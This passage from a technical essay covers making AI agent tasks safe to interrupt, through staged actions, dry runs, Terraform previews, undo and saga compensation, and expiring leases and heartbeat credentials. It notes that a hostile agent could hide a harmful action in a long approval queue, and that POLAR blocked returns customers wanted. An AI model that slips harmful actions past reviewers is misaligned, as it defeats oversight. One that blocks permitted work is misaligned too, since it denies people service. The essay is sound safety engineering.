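If the work was complete and a person had approved it, whether the committing program should finish the job depends on why the agent stopped. It should normally finish after a power cut, but wait if an operator stopped the agent, because that work may be the reason for the stop. Killing the agent doesn't stop a separate program that is emptying an outbox, as with the worker that kept sending the kettle refunds, so the operator needs a fence there too. Approvals should also be limited, as in Cordon, which ties each one to a particular action, destination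 and period so that an old approval can't release something the agent added later.

Staged work also goes out of date. If an agent is killed on Friday after editing a price list and a colleague updates the real one on Monday, committing the agent's version on Tuesday would erase the colleague's changes. Software can detect that a file has changed, but it takes a person to notice that a drafted reply no longer makes sense.

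### Wrapping every service

Most services act on a request as soon as they receive it. In *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?*, miclchen proposes putting a layer of software between the agent and every service it uses, so that emails become drafts and deleted files go to the trash. The layer would sort actions into three groups. Harmless actions, such as reading a calendar, go through immediately. Internal emails, calendar events and edits to shared documents wait in a queue until a person approves them in batches. Purchases, messages to outsiders and permanent deletions each need explicit approval.

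The essay describes a recruiting agent that ends a session with 17 queued actions: eight email drafts, three interviews, five changes to candidates' records and a message to the hiring manager. If somebody kills the agent before the review, all 17 are still harmless.

miclchen guesses that reviewing a batch like this, which represents about an hour of the agent's work, takes three to five minutes. Review only helps if people read the changes. In 80 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, a contributing cause was that the user had let the agent act without asking. A reviewer facing a long queue may likewise approve everything, and miclchen warns that a hostile agent could hide one harmful action among many routine ones.

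Staging also causes delays. An email the agent writes at 2:00 may not go out until someone reviews it at 3:00. That is fine for scheduling an interview, but in an emergency the email could be useless by then. And nobody can reply to a draft, so a task that needs a reply has to stop there.

Each service also needs its own wrapper. Gmail has drafts, but many customer databases don't support tentative changes, so the wrapper has to store the change and apply it later. Slack's scheduled messages, which miclchen lists among the features that wrappers could use, are a poor choice for kill-safety because they go out at their set time even if the agent has been killed by then. It is safer to use a queue that sends nothing without approval.

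The agent may also treat a queued email as sent. It might then write a follow-up that refers to the first email, and the recipient could get the follow-up first, or get it alone if the reviewer rejects the original. The layer could show the agent which actions are pending, as Atomix does, but then the agent has to plan around emails that may never go out. The layer could instead simulate a world where the pending actions have already happened, but then one rejection can invalidate many later steps.

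Reviewers can also create partial states. If a reviewer approves the calendar event for an interview but rejects the email that explains it, the candidate gets an appointment with no explanation. The queue should therefore present actions that belong together as a single item to accept or reject.

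## Dry runs and previews

A dry run reports what a real call would do without changing anything. Killing an agent during a dry run usually does no harm because, unlike staging, it leaves no changes that somebody has to commit or discard. The report's value depends on how much of the real call the service runs before it stops.

### What different previews check

The simplest dry runs check only whether the caller has permission. EC2, Amazon's service for renting servers, accepts a DryRun option on a request to launch them. According to AWS's *RunInstances*, the reply is a DryRunOperation error if the caller has permission and an UnauthorizedOperation error if not. An agent that treats every error as a failure would misread the first one. A launch that passes the dry run can still fail, because the account may already be at its server limit. In AWS's encryption-key service, the same option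 also checks that the caller has filled in the request correctly.

A Kubernetes dry run is much closer to the real call. When a request includes the dry-run option, Kubernetes carries out every stage except the final save. It fills in default values, applies the cluster's rules and returns the object it would have saved.

Some of those rules have side effects. The quota check, for example, reduces the available quota as requests arrive, so a dry run could have used up quota for a change that was never made. *KEP-576*, the Kubernetes design document for dry runs, called for developers to review all the built-in checks and change any with side effects. Companies can also add their own checks, and Kubernetes relies on them to declare whether each one has side effects. It refuses a dry run that would trigger a check declared to have them, but a check wrongly declared safe would still run.

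The reply to a Kubernetes dry run looks like the reply to a real request and has the same status code. If a harness logs only replies, a restarted agent could conclude that the killed one made a change it had only previewed. The harness should log the whole request, including the dry-run option. Some details in the reply, such as network addresses, will probably differ in the real run, so the agent shouldn't copy them into later steps.

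Kubernetes also requires the same permission for a dry run as for the real change. Kubernetes permissions alone therefore can't limit an agent to previews, so something outside the model has to add the dry-run option to every request.

A dry run of a single request is less useful when one step depends on another. A dry run of the first step doesn't save any changes, so a dry run of the second runs as if the first had never happened. Terraform, HashiCorp's tool for managing cloud infrastructure, avoids this by computing a list of changes for the whole job. The user describes the desired servers, databases and so on in a configuration. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* explains that Terraform reads what already exists, compares it with the configuration and lists the actions that would make the two match. Terraform marks values it can't determine yet as "known after apply".

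However, Terraform doesn't send the requests that make the changes until it applies the plan. HashiCorp's *Apply Terraform configuration* lists duplicate names and resource limits among the common reasons an apply fails. AWS's *Update CloudFormation stacks using change sets* likewise warns that previews in CloudFormation, a similar tool, don't guarantee a successful update.

If a tool has no preview, a language model can predict the result from the request and the tool's documentation. A model can do this for almost any action, including an email to a customer, but the prediction is only a guess. The model can't account for a quota it hasn't been told about, and it may share the agent's mistaken assumptions. Models can misjudge even changes that have already happened, as Claude Code sometimes did in the YoloFS tests. A harness should label the prediction clearly so that a reviewer doesn't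 mistake it for a report from the service.

### What a preview adds to kill-safety

Previews make a task less likely to fail partway. Suppose a task has ten steps, and the service has a 2% chance of rejecting the call at each step. The chance that the task completes at least one step but not all ten is 0.98 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 16%. If previews catch three quarters of the rejections before the first real step, the chance falls to about 4%.

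A preview doesn't change the chance that someone kills the agent partway through a task, or the states a kill can leave behind. It can help make an unsafe task kill-safe only if somebody reads it and changes the task.

A preview can at least show that the order of the steps is dangerous. When HashiCorp's tutorial replaces one of its three servers, the plan shows that Terraform will destroy the old one and then create the new one. This is the same mistake as revoking an access key before creating its replacement. In the tutorial's run, creating the new server took 42 seconds after the old one was destroyed. A kill between the two steps would leave two servers instead of three, or none if the team had only one. Someone who read the plan first could tell Terraform to create the new server before destroying the old one.

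A successor can also use a saved preview to see what the killed agent intended. According to HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan*, a saved plan contains each action with the values before and after it, except those Terraform can't determine yet. The file can contain passwords in plain text, so it needs careful handling. Terraform also applies a saved plan without asking for approval. If an operator killed the agent for misbehaving, the plan is useful evidence, but the operator should move it away from any automatic process that might apply it.

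### A Terraform apply killed after 45 seconds

Terraform records the resources it manages in a state file. When it applies a plan, it locks the file so that nobody else can change it, carries out the actions, updates the file and releases the lock.

HashiCorp's tutorial applies a plan with five resources: a random name, a storage bucket and three servers. Suppose a team runs the same plan, keeps its state file on a remote service, and loses power on the machine running Terraform after 45 seconds. With the tutorial's timings, this is what the kill would leave:

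| Resource | Finishes after | At the kill | In the saved state file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random name | 0 seconds | Chosen | Yes |
| Bucket | 2 seconds | Exists | Yes |
| First server | 33 seconds | Running | Yes |
| Second server | 43 seconds | Running | No |
| Third server | 53 seconds | Request under way, may still finish | No |

The second server is missing from the file because Terraform doesn't save remote state after every change. It waits for a change at least 20 seconds after the last save, or after the first change if it hasn't saved yet. The first server triggers a save at 33 seconds, but the second finishes only ten seconds later. apparentlymart (2023) introduced this rule in *backend/local*, explaining that saving after every change had exceeded some storage services' rate limits and cluttered the file's history. Before the rule, a kill partway through an apply lost all changes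 Terraform hadn't yet saved remotely.

Terraform can't automatically roll back a partly completed apply, so any buckets or servers it has already created stay. The state lock stays too, and the next run can't start until someone removes it. Terraform also takes the lock while it computes a plan, so even killing a preview can block everyone else.

Removing the lock is easy but risky, because the first process may still be running somewhere. HashiCorp's *Recovering from State Disasters* tells users not to remove the lock until they are "completely certain" what happened to that process. Leftover locks are familiar enough that the UK Ministry of Justice gives its engineers instructions for clearing them in *Delete terraform state lock*.

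Once the lock is gone, a careless restart creates duplicate servers. Terraform's state file lists one server and the configuration specifies three, so Terraform plans two more. If the third server's original request also went through, the team now pays for five servers. Terraform has no record of two of them, so its destroy command won't remove them.

If names have to be unique, the restart fails instead. A user in *Control+C interrupts while performing terraform apply, how to recover* describes a resource that Terraform had created but not recorded. The next apply took at least half an hour to report that the resource already existed.

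The saved plan makes the repair easier when there is also a log of Terraform's progress. In this example, the plan lists five resources and the log shows that four were finished, so only the third server is in doubt. The log is useful after a power cut only if it is on another machine. In *How does terraform update the state file?*, crazylnx asked how to find out what a run had created before a power failure, and one reply recommended keeping both the plan's output and the progress log.

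A graceful shutdown would have avoided most of this. After one interrupt signal, Terraform saves its state immediately, starts nothing new and waits for running actions to finish, which here would have taken about eight more seconds. It waits because most web services have no way to cancel a write, as a reply in *Provisioning Terraform via ssh can result in corrupted files* explains. For that reason, apparentlymart recommends sending an interrupt at a first deadline and a hard kill only at a later one, which works for a planned stop but not for a power cut.

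Other tools handle this case better. Pulumi's *State management and snapshots* explains that Pulumi records a "pending operation" before some kinds of step, so a record remains if the step is interrupted. CloudFormation runs on AWS's side, so killing the agent that started an update doesn't interrupt the update. If the update hits an error, CloudFormation can restore the infrastructure to its earlier state (AWS, 2025).

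### Previews go out of date

Suppose that at 2:00 an agent previews deleting 12 inactive customer accounts, and a manager approves the deletion at 3:00. If one of the customers logged in at 2:30, the deletion will remove an active account, even though the preview was correct at 2:00.

Data may change between the preview and the real call, so the tool should tie the real call to the version the agent previewed and refuse the call if that version has changed. Kubernetes supports this with conditional updates, which rely on a version number on each object. The agent has to take the number from the object it read before the preview, because the number in a dry run's reply may be different.

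A version number protects only one object. If a preview depended on five objects, the service would have to check all five in the same step as the change, but Kubernetes doesn't support transactions across multiple objects.

Each new version of Terraform's state file gets a higher serial number, and a saved plan contains the number of the version it was based on. As *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* explains, Terraform refuses to apply the plan unless this number matches the latest file's. A reply in *Showing what has changed on stale plan* points out that this check can be too strict, because the file can change in ways that don't affect the plan. An unnecessary refusal does little harm, since the user can make a new plan.

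More seriously, the check covers only Terraform's own record, the state file. In HashiCorp's tutorial, the user saves a plan to put a file in a bucket, deletes the bucket without using Terraform, and then applies the plan. The state file hasn't changed, so Terraform accepts the plan and fails only when AWS reports that the bucket doesn't exist. That failure is harmless, but a plan to overwrite a setting could succeed even if a colleague had just corrected it.

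CloudFormation's standard previews have a similar gap, because they compare the new configuration with the last one deployed and miss changes people made outside CloudFormation. In November 2025, AWS added a type of preview that also checks the current state of the resources.

A kill can also prevent Terraform's check from rejecting an old plan. In the 45-second example, the save at 33 seconds raised the serial number, so Terraform would refuse to apply the old plan again. If the kill had come at 15 seconds, the bucket would exist but Terraform wouldn't have saved anything, so the serial number would still match. Once someone removed the lock, applying the same plan again would create a second bucket and could duplicate any servers whose requests had gone through.

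### A test of tools built for agents

Pan and Hou built previews into the tools of a work-order system that businesses use to manage their stores. A call goes through up to six phases: search, resolve, preview, execute, verify and recover. If an agent asks for a repair ticket for the "downtown branch", the tool finds the matching store, and the preview shows which store it chose and which employee would get the job. The agent then confirms, and the tool creates the ticket.

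If the action needs a manager's approval, the system saves the request and runs it after approval with the same details. This prevents the agent from changing the request after the manager has seen it, but the store's records can still change while the request waits.

Pan and Hou compared these tools with ordinary ones on 50 tasks, using the model MiniMax-M2.7 for both. The agent completed 44 tasks with the new tools and 32 with the ordinary ones. It recovered from 8 of 11 errors with the new tools, compared with 2 of 16 with the ordinary ones.

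A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, but its size is very uncertain. The 95% interval is 43% to 90% for 8 out of 11, and 3% to 36% for 2 out of 16. The two groups also contain different errors, because each set of tools produced its own, so the 11 may have been easier to fix.

The experiment provides even less evidence about previews, because the new tools differed from the ordinary ones in several ways. They accepted descriptions instead of exact identifiers and suggested corrections after an error. The number of tasks with wrong or invented identifiers fell from 14 to 2, which probably explains much of the improvement. Of the system's 85 tools, 40 can change something, but only 25 have a preview phase. Pan and Hou also didn't kill any agents. To measure how much previews contribute to kill-safety, they would have to turn off only the preview phase, kill the agent at random points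 in both versions, and compare what it left behind.

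## Undoing changes after the agent has stopped

Staging and previews only help before a change takes effect. If an agent is killed after booking a room, changing a price or deleting a folder, it can't undo the change itself. Another program or a person may be able to, but only if a record of how to reverse each action already exists outside the agent.

### Restoring and compensating

Restoration puts back exactly what was there before, such as an earlier version of a wiki page. Compensation offsets an effect with a further action, such as a refund. A customer who is refunded a $40 charge gets the money back, but the card statement shows both transactions, and the charge may have overdrawn the account before the refund arrived.

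Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for exact restoration:

- The service's history or a copy made before the action records the earlier state in full.
- Whoever runs the undo already has the authority to write that state back, without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Suppose an agent changes the price of a kettle from $40 to $4 and is then killed. If the shop saved the old price, a cleanup program with permission to edit prices can restore it. But if a customer has already ordered a kettle for $4, the shop also has to compensate for the change, either by honoring the order or by canceling it and apologizing.

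A kill makes all three requirements harder to meet. Nobody can save the old price once the agent has overwritten it. An operator who kills an agent often revokes its credentials too, so the cleanup program needs its own. The longer the wrong price stays up before someone notices the kill, the more likely a customer is to see it.

Undoing a change can leave something behind even when no outsider is involved. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, a tool created a table in a SQLite database and a second command deleted it. SQLite had also created an internal table for numbering rows, which remained in the database, empty. The leftover table is harmless, but Waghmare and Sufi count the deletion as compensation because it didn't fully restore the database.

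### Writing the undo down first

An agent that books a hotel room should do it in this order:

1. Save a record, marked "pending", of the booking it is about to make, an identifier for that booking, and how to cancel it.
2. Send the booking request with the identifier.
3. Save the hotel's reply, including the booking reference, and mark the record "done".

The record has to be somewhere that survives the agent and that the cleanup program can read.

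| Where the kill lands | The room | The record | What cleanup finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before step 1 | Not booked | None | Nothing to undo |
| Between steps 1 and 2 | Not booked | Pending | No booking with that identifier |
| While the request is in flight | Not booked yet, but may be soon | Pending | No booking with that identifier |
| After the hotel books the room, before step 3 | Booked | Pending, no booking reference | A booking to cancel |
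| After step 3 | Booked | Done, with booking reference | A booking to cancel if the trip is incomplete |

If the agent booked the room first and was killed before writing the record, the room would stay booked and the cleanup program would have no record of it.

Even with the right order, a kill just before step 3 can make the booking hard to cancel. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that records each call as pending before it runs and as completed afterwards. To cancel a flight, the software needs the confirmation reference from the airline's reply, which it won't have if the kill comes before it saves the reply. The identifier from step 1 solves the problem if the company lets software look up or cancel bookings with it. Otherwise somebody has to phone with the guest's name and dates, so the record should include those too.

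The cleanup program can't tell the second and third rows apart. If it finds no booking and closes the record, a request still in flight may book the room a minute later. If the hotel supports fences, the program should install one before it checks for a booking. Otherwise, it should keep the record open and check again later. A hotel could also save any cancellation it receives for an unknown identifier and refuse the matching booking if it arrives later.

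An agent must not change data until the record contains a complete copy of the old value. Waghmare and Sufi count a backup toward restorability only if the software confirms it before the call. In their tests, the software withheld the edit when the backup was unavailable.

### The undo can be interrupted too

The cleanup program can also be killed. Suppose it is refunding customers whom an agent charged by mistake, and it is killed after sending a refund but before recording it. When it restarts, it may send the refund again. Each undo therefore needs to be safe to repeat, for example by having its own idempotency key.

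Suppose the agent cut a price from $40 to $4. Undoing this with "set the price to $40" is safe to repeat, unlike "raise the price by $36". A conditional call, "set the price to $40 if it is still $4", is better because it also leaves the price alone if a manager has since changed it.

An undo can also fail permanently, for instance if the hotel's cancellation deadline has passed. The rollback algorithm in Perera and colleagues' paper works backwards through the agent's actions, then stops and reports an error at the first undo that fails. If the hotel refused to cancel, the flight booked before it would stay booked too. After a kill, it would be better to continue with any undo that doesn't depend on the failed one and leave the rest to a person.

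If Perera and colleagues' software can't find an undo for a tool, it also treats the tool as having no side effects, which they acknowledge is a simplification. This is a bad default for cleaning up after a kill, because a sent email has no undo and the operator needs to know that it was sent.

Undoing an action also takes time, so it makes a task kill-safe only if the state the agent left is acceptable until the cleanup finishes. An unwanted hotel booking that lasts five minutes usually does no harm, but a list of salaries that stays on a public website for five minutes does harm even if the cleanup program then restores the page exactly.

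### Cancel, but don't resume

If the cleanup program finds a flight booking but no hotel booking, it shouldn't book a room unless someone asks it to, because the record doesn't show whether anyone still wants the trip.

Cancelling a booking can also be a mistake, for example when the traveler is already on the plane. But the designer can decide in advance which bookings the program may cancel, until when and at what cost, just as they can prepare a fallback for a meeting when only some of the invitations have gone out. Resuming a task, by contrast, requires new decisions in a situation nobody planned for.

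Much existing recovery software is built for cases where a call has failed but somebody still wants the task done. Perera and colleagues' software first retries the call, then queries a language model for an alternative, and rolls back only if both fail. This is sensible while the agent is running, but after a kill the software should go straight to rolling back.

Language models also have trouble continuing from a half-changed state. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave agents 165 web tasks, such as finding a route or editing a shop's records, but left out or altered part of each request. About 60% of the way through each task, a user message added, corrected or withdrew a detail, and the agent continued from the pages as it had left them. When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 55% of the tasks, and the other five models completed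 22% to 44%.

In one task, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user gave a new starting point. In a failed run, the agent could acknowledge the change but leave the old address in the map's "From" box, and so report times for the wrong route.

These are older models, and current ones probably do better. Some failures may also have happened because the tasks were hard, since Zou and colleagues mainly compared the interrupted agents with agents that never received the message, not with agents that had the full request from the start. On the other hand, nobody killed these agents, so they could still see what they had done, while an agent restarted after a kill may have only its records.

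### From sagas to agents

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed pairing each step with an undo. They were trying to fix a problem with long database transactions, which held on to resources and delayed shorter ones. A saga splits a long transaction into steps T₁ to Tₙ that commit separately, each with a compensating transaction, C₁ to Cₙ. The database system guarantees that one of two sequences runs:

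T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

or

T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁.

If an agent books a flight and a hotel but can't rent a car, the saga's undo steps cancel the hotel and then the flight. Reverse order is safer because later steps may depend on earlier ones. Unlike changes inside an ordinary transaction, the bookings are visible to other people before the saga finishes, so someone may act on a booking that is later cancelled.

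The database system can give this guarantee because it can recover after the program that started the saga has stopped. A harness can't give the same guarantee by itself, because it stops when the agent does.

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is an early proposal for undoing the actions of language-model agents. Patil and colleagues argue that the agent should act first and offer an undo, because people often find it easier to judge an action's result than to check the code beforehand. GoEX keeps a table of actions and the calls that reverse them. If an action isn't in the table, a language model suggests a reverse call, and GoEX records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues accept that the model may be wrong once for each new action. That is too often for something like a large bank transfer, so developers can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to the actions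 in it.

For databases, GoEX can test the model's undo on a small mock database, or it can hold a transaction open until the user decides whether to keep the changes. Killing the agent while the transaction is open is harmless because the database discards the transaction. When an action has no undo, GoEX limits the damage by restricting which services the agent can reach. Patil and colleagues describe a working program but don't measure how often its undos succeed.

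In *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025), a language model writes the steps of a workflow and a compensation for each. If a step fails, SagaLLM runs the compensations in reverse order, then makes a new plan and reruns the affected part. The model writes the compensations before the workflow starts, but SagaLLM registers each one for rollback only after its step has committed. A kill between the commit and the registration could leave a booked hotel room that the rollback won't cancel. Registering the compensation before the step commits would close this gap.

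Chang and Geng tested models on four planning problems, such as getting wedding guests to a photo session on time. These were case studies without success rates, and the models wrote schedules rather than making real bookings. Still, the case studies show models losing track of what has already happened. For example, after a traffic alert at 1:00, DeepSeek R1 told a driver to set off for the airport, although the driver had arrived there at 12:40.

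Perera and colleagues compared their software with SagaLLM, whose published code they had to repair first. In one test, an agent booked flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so the first two had to be cancelled. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, their software succeeded in two of three runs and SagaLLM in one. An ordinary agent failed all three runs, with or without instructions on how to recover. With the more capable GPT-5.4, all four methods failed every time.

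Three runs are too few to rank the methods, but they show that even cancelling two bookings can go wrong. In these tests, Perera and colleagues' software relied on a language model to find the undo action for each tool. Developers can supply these actions themselves, which is safer. In another test, with an impossible task, SagaLLM replanned ten times and ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it stopped.

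**STRATUS.** Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a group of agents that repair failing cloud services. STRATUS records each change on a stack, and if a repair doesn't work, a separate undo agent reverses the changes from the most recent to the oldest. It refuses any action that has no undo. After each repair, it calculates how badly the system is doing:

μ = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service agreements + w₃ × unhealthy machines.

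The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive. STRATUS keeps the repair if the system is still running and μ is no higher than before. Otherwise it undoes the repair and tries another.

STRATUS, running on GPT-4o, solved 9 of 13 repair problems when it could undo a failed repair and retry. It solved only three when it could retry but not undo, and two when it had a single attempt. Undoing helped because a failed repair often left the system in a worse state for the next attempt.

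Chen, Pan and colleagues prove that μ never rises above its starting level, but only when it is measured between repairs. In one of their examples, a repair shuts down every copy of a service, installs a patch and starts three copies again, and μ rises from 15 to 22 before falling to 11. If STRATUS were killed after the shutdown, the service would stay down until something else ran the undo. The undo agent works through the stack without a language model, so it could run as a separate program, with the stack saved on disk. The proof assumes that every undo is exact and that nobody else is changing the system.

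**POLAR.** Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, check for an undo before the agent acts. POLAR searches a handwritten list of which tools can reverse which, and blocks a change if it can't find a good enough way back. It scores each undo step u from 0 for irreversible to 1 for an exact reversal, with deductions for losses such as cancellation fees. The score of a whole undo sequence π is that of its weakest step:

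φ(π) = min φ(u) over every step u in π.

POLAR blocks the change if this score is below 0.80.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Average task scores improved in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the six models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on the airline tasks. Scores for the shop mostly fell, probably because POLAR blocked returns and exchanges that customers wanted.

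Caution alone may explain the airline gains. Kang and colleagues also tested a version that accepted only exact reversals. The airline's list has none, so this version blocked almost every change, yet it gained 0.087 points, more than the full version's 0.080 in the same set of tests. POLAR never runs the undo it finds, so the experiment doesn't show whether those undos would work. Its search could still help with kill-safety if the harness saved the result before each call.

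There is little evidence from real use for these ways of undoing an agent's changes. The review *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) found that evidence for practices such as rolling back an agent's actions came mainly from code repositories and test environments, and it found only one production study of agent applications.

### How many tools have an undo?

Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools from 20 MCP servers into five "reversibility classes":

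| Class | What it means | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Changes nothing | 333 |
| R1 | Someone can restore the earlier state exactly | 31 |
| R2 | A known action can compensate at a limited cost | 18 |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 |
| R4 | Irreversible | 115 |

Of the 203 tools that can change something, 115 (57%) are in the irreversible class. Only 49 are in the two classes where a cleanup program could be expected to undo the change by itself.

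The share of agents' changes that are irreversible may differ from 57%, because agents use some tools far more than others. The labels are also deliberately cautious. A tool usually gets the class of its most harmful possible action, although specific, safer requests can get a lower class. For example, the tool for changing data in SQLite is in R4, but Waghmare and Sufi could reverse its updates in tests where they saved the old values first.

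The registry's labels are only drafts, and a review of 150 of them found weak agreement. Sufi rated 148 tools and matched the registry on only 75. Sufi rated another 67 higher, meaning harder to undo, and six lower. The disagreement was greatest for the 31 tools that the registry classed as exactly restorable. Sufi agreed on one of them and put 15 in R2, ten in R3 and five in R4.

The review can't settle which labels are right, because Sufi is a coauthor and mostly approved ratings that an AI had proposed. Some differences arose because the rules were unclear, for example about whether to count a notification that a change sends to other people. Even so, a designer shouldn't rely on an R1 label without testing the undo.

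### Undoing around other people's work

Restoring a backup can erase whatever other people have done since the agent's change, just as committing out-of-date staged work can.

Waghmare and Sufi tested this with four small text files and three ways of undoing an agent's edit. The results were the same for all four files:

| What the colleague did | Restore the whole backup | Restore only if nobody has changed the file | Merge |
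|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
| Edited another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Removes only the agent's edit |
| Edited the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

The merge compares the backup, the agent's version and the current file to work out who changed what. When the agent's edit and a later edit are on the same line, the merge leaves the decision to a person.

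The same problem affected other tools. In Git, an agent made a commit and a colleague added another on top. An undo that moved the branch back by one commit removed the colleague's commit and kept the agent's. In SQLite, an agent created a table and a colleague added a row to it, so undoing the agent's change by deleting the table also deleted the row. The database then matched its original state, and a test that checked only for that would have passed. The test also has to check that later work survived.

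A running agent may undo its mistake within seconds, but hours or days can pass before anyone cleans up after one that was killed, which gives other people more time to build on its changes. The record of each change should therefore include the new value as well as the old one, so that the cleanup program can tell whether anyone has changed the data since.

In these experiments, colleagues made their edits before the undo began. The experiments didn't include crashes or edits made during the undo. To be safe in those cases, the service would need to check and restore in a single step, as with a fence.

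### Soft deletion and undo windows

Soft deletion hides a file or record but keeps it for a while, as a trash folder does. STRATUS moves files to a backup volume instead of deleting them, and Patil and colleagues suggest saving a copy of an email before an agent deletes it. If the backup is on another disk, the tool should finish the copy before it removes the original, so that killing the agent between the two steps leaves two copies rather than none.

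An action's undo window is the time during which someone can still reverse it. A killed agent can't track these windows, so its record should include the time each one closes. For example, if an agent moves a file to the trash and the trash empties before anyone notices that the agent was killed, the file is lost. A service could prevent this by suspending permanent deletion of files the killed agent moved to the trash until someone has reviewed them.

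The "undo send" button in some mail programs works by delaying the email for a few seconds. Like a scheduled message, the email may still go out if the agent is killed during the delay, so the button helps only if the cleanup program can cancel the email before the delay ends.

Whether an undo works can depend on details you can't tell from the tool's name. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved drafts and then reopened them. Chromium and Firefox restored text in plain text boxes, but Safari didn't. Drafts in rich-text editors, which allow formatting, came back empty in all three. An agent's "close tab" tool could therefore be reversible on one website but lose the user's draft on another.

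Soft deletion is also the wrong choice when data must be permanently erased. If a customer asks a company to erase their records and the agent is killed after moving them to the trash, the request is unfinished because the records still exist. The system needs to empty the trash on schedule, whether or not anyone restarts the agent.

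## Claims and permissions that expire by themselves

A lease expires unless its holder renews it, so a killed agent loses whatever it held when the lease runs out. Of the five designs, only leases allow cleanup without anyone acting after the kill. An undo, for example, works only if somebody notices that the agent has gone and starts the cleanup.

*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed permissions that expire by themselves, called leases, for networks in which computers kept copies of files from a shared server. The server gave each computer a lease on its copy. During the lease, anyone else who wanted to change the file needed the holder's permission. If the holder had crashed, the server waited for the lease to run out and then allowed the change. A crash could therefore delay other people's work, but it didn't leave anyone with wrong data. *Leases* favors terms as short as 10 seconds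 and assumes that the computers' clocks roughly agree.

An agent can hold a lease on a resource, such as a hotel room, a file lock, a rented server or money reserved on a customer's card. When the lease ends, others can use the resource again. An agent can also hold a lease on authority, such as a login credential that stops working after an hour. When that lease ends, services refuse the agent's new requests but do not undo those they have already accepted.

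### A room held for ten minutes

Suppose an agent holds a hotel room while it looks for a flight. Each hold lasts 10 minutes, and the harness renews it every 3 minutes. If the agent is killed, the room becomes free again 7 to 10 minutes later, plus any clock error. The exact time depends on how recently the harness renewed the hold.

The hotel may also release the room while the agent is still working, because renewals can get lost. After a successful renewal, the harness tries again at 3, 6 and 9 minutes, and the hold lapses only if all three attempts fail. If each attempt fails independently 1% of the time, the chance that all three fail is 0.01³, or one in a million.

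If a hold lasts T minutes and the harness tries to renew it every r minutes, the harness gets m = ⌈T/r⌉ − 1 attempts before the hold lapses (⌈ ⌉ means rounding up). If each attempt fails with probability p, the chance of a false release is pᵐ.

| Term | Renewed every | Longest block after a kill | Chance of a false release | Shortest outage that can cause one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 3 minutes | 4 minutes | 1 in 100 | A moment |
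| 7 minutes | 3 minutes | 7 minutes | 1 in 10,000 | 3 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 3 minutes | 10 minutes | 1 in 1 million | 6 minutes |
| 13 minutes | 3 minutes | 13 minutes | 1 in 100 million | 9 minutes |
| 4 minutes | 1 minute | 4 minutes | 1 in 1 million | 2 minutes |

The fourth column assumes that renewals fail independently, but in an outage they fail together. The quick release in the last row therefore carries more risk than the table shows, in addition to requiring more messages. With the 10-minute hold, a 6-minute network outage can block all three renewal attempts, and a 9-minute outage always does. An agent that held a room continuously for a month would renew it 14,400 times, which gives a 1.4% chance of a false release if failures are independent, but a single 9-minute outage during that month would make a false release certain.

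Frequent renewals protect a hold against lost messages, but only a longer term protects it against an outage, and that also keeps the room blocked for longer after the agent is killed. The hotel can't avoid this tradeoff, because it can't tell whether a silent agent has been killed or has lost its connection. It can at least extend every hold by the length of any outage in its own booking system.

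### When expiry does harm

A lease makes killing the agent harmless only if it is safe for the lease to expire. This is usually true of a room hold, but for a firewall rule it depends on what the rule does. If the agent opened a network port for maintenance, the port closes again when the rule expires, but a rule that blocks an attacker's address would let the attacker back in.

A lock can expire while the file it protects is half changed, so the next program to take the lock reads a broken file. The agent can prevent this by staging its changes in a separate copy. Expiry can also cancel one of two reservations that are needed together. If an agent holds a flight and a hotel room but is killed after confirming only the flight, the room hold lapses and the traveler has nowhere to stay.

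Renewals also have to stop when the agent does. Suppose they run in a separate process so that holds don't lapse while the model is slow. If an operator kills only the harness, that process keeps renewing and the room stays blocked indefinitely. A background thread inside the harness would stop with it, but would also keep renewing for an agent that is stuck in a loop. A better rule is to renew only if the agent has recently finished a step. The hotel can also cap the total length of a hold at, say, an hour, which limits the damage if renewals fail to stop.

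Finally, an agent may pause and wake up after its lease has ended. Suppose someone closes a laptop at 2:00 while an agent on it holds a lock, and opens it again at 2:30. The agent carries on from the same instruction as if no time had passed. Checking the lock before each write isn't enough, because the pause might come between the check and the write. The service itself has to reject the late write, with a fence like the one for the kettle refunds.

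### Permission that needs a heartbeat

The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) says agents' credentials range from permanent ones to tokens that expire automatically. A fixed expiry time is a slow way to cut off access because it has to allow for the longest job the agent might do. *Agent Credential Attestation Protocol (ACAP)* (Yakung, 2026), a proposed internet specification, requires that a credential passed to a subagent not outlive its parent credential. That is sensible, but if the parent credential has 50 minutes left when someone kills the main agent, expiry alone could leave the subagent working for another 50 minutes.

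Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, makes a subagent's permission depend on regular signs of life from its parent. With the recommended settings, it works like this:

1. Every 10 seconds, the parent signs a short message containing the number of the current 10-second interval, and sends it to its subagents. This is the heartbeat.
2. A subagent attaches its latest heartbeat, and its own signature, to each request.
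3. The service checks both signatures and refuses the request if the heartbeat is more than three intervals old.

The service needs only a clock and a saved copy of the parent's public key, which lets it check the parent's signatures. It doesn't have to contact anyone, so the method works even when a network failure blocks a stop command.

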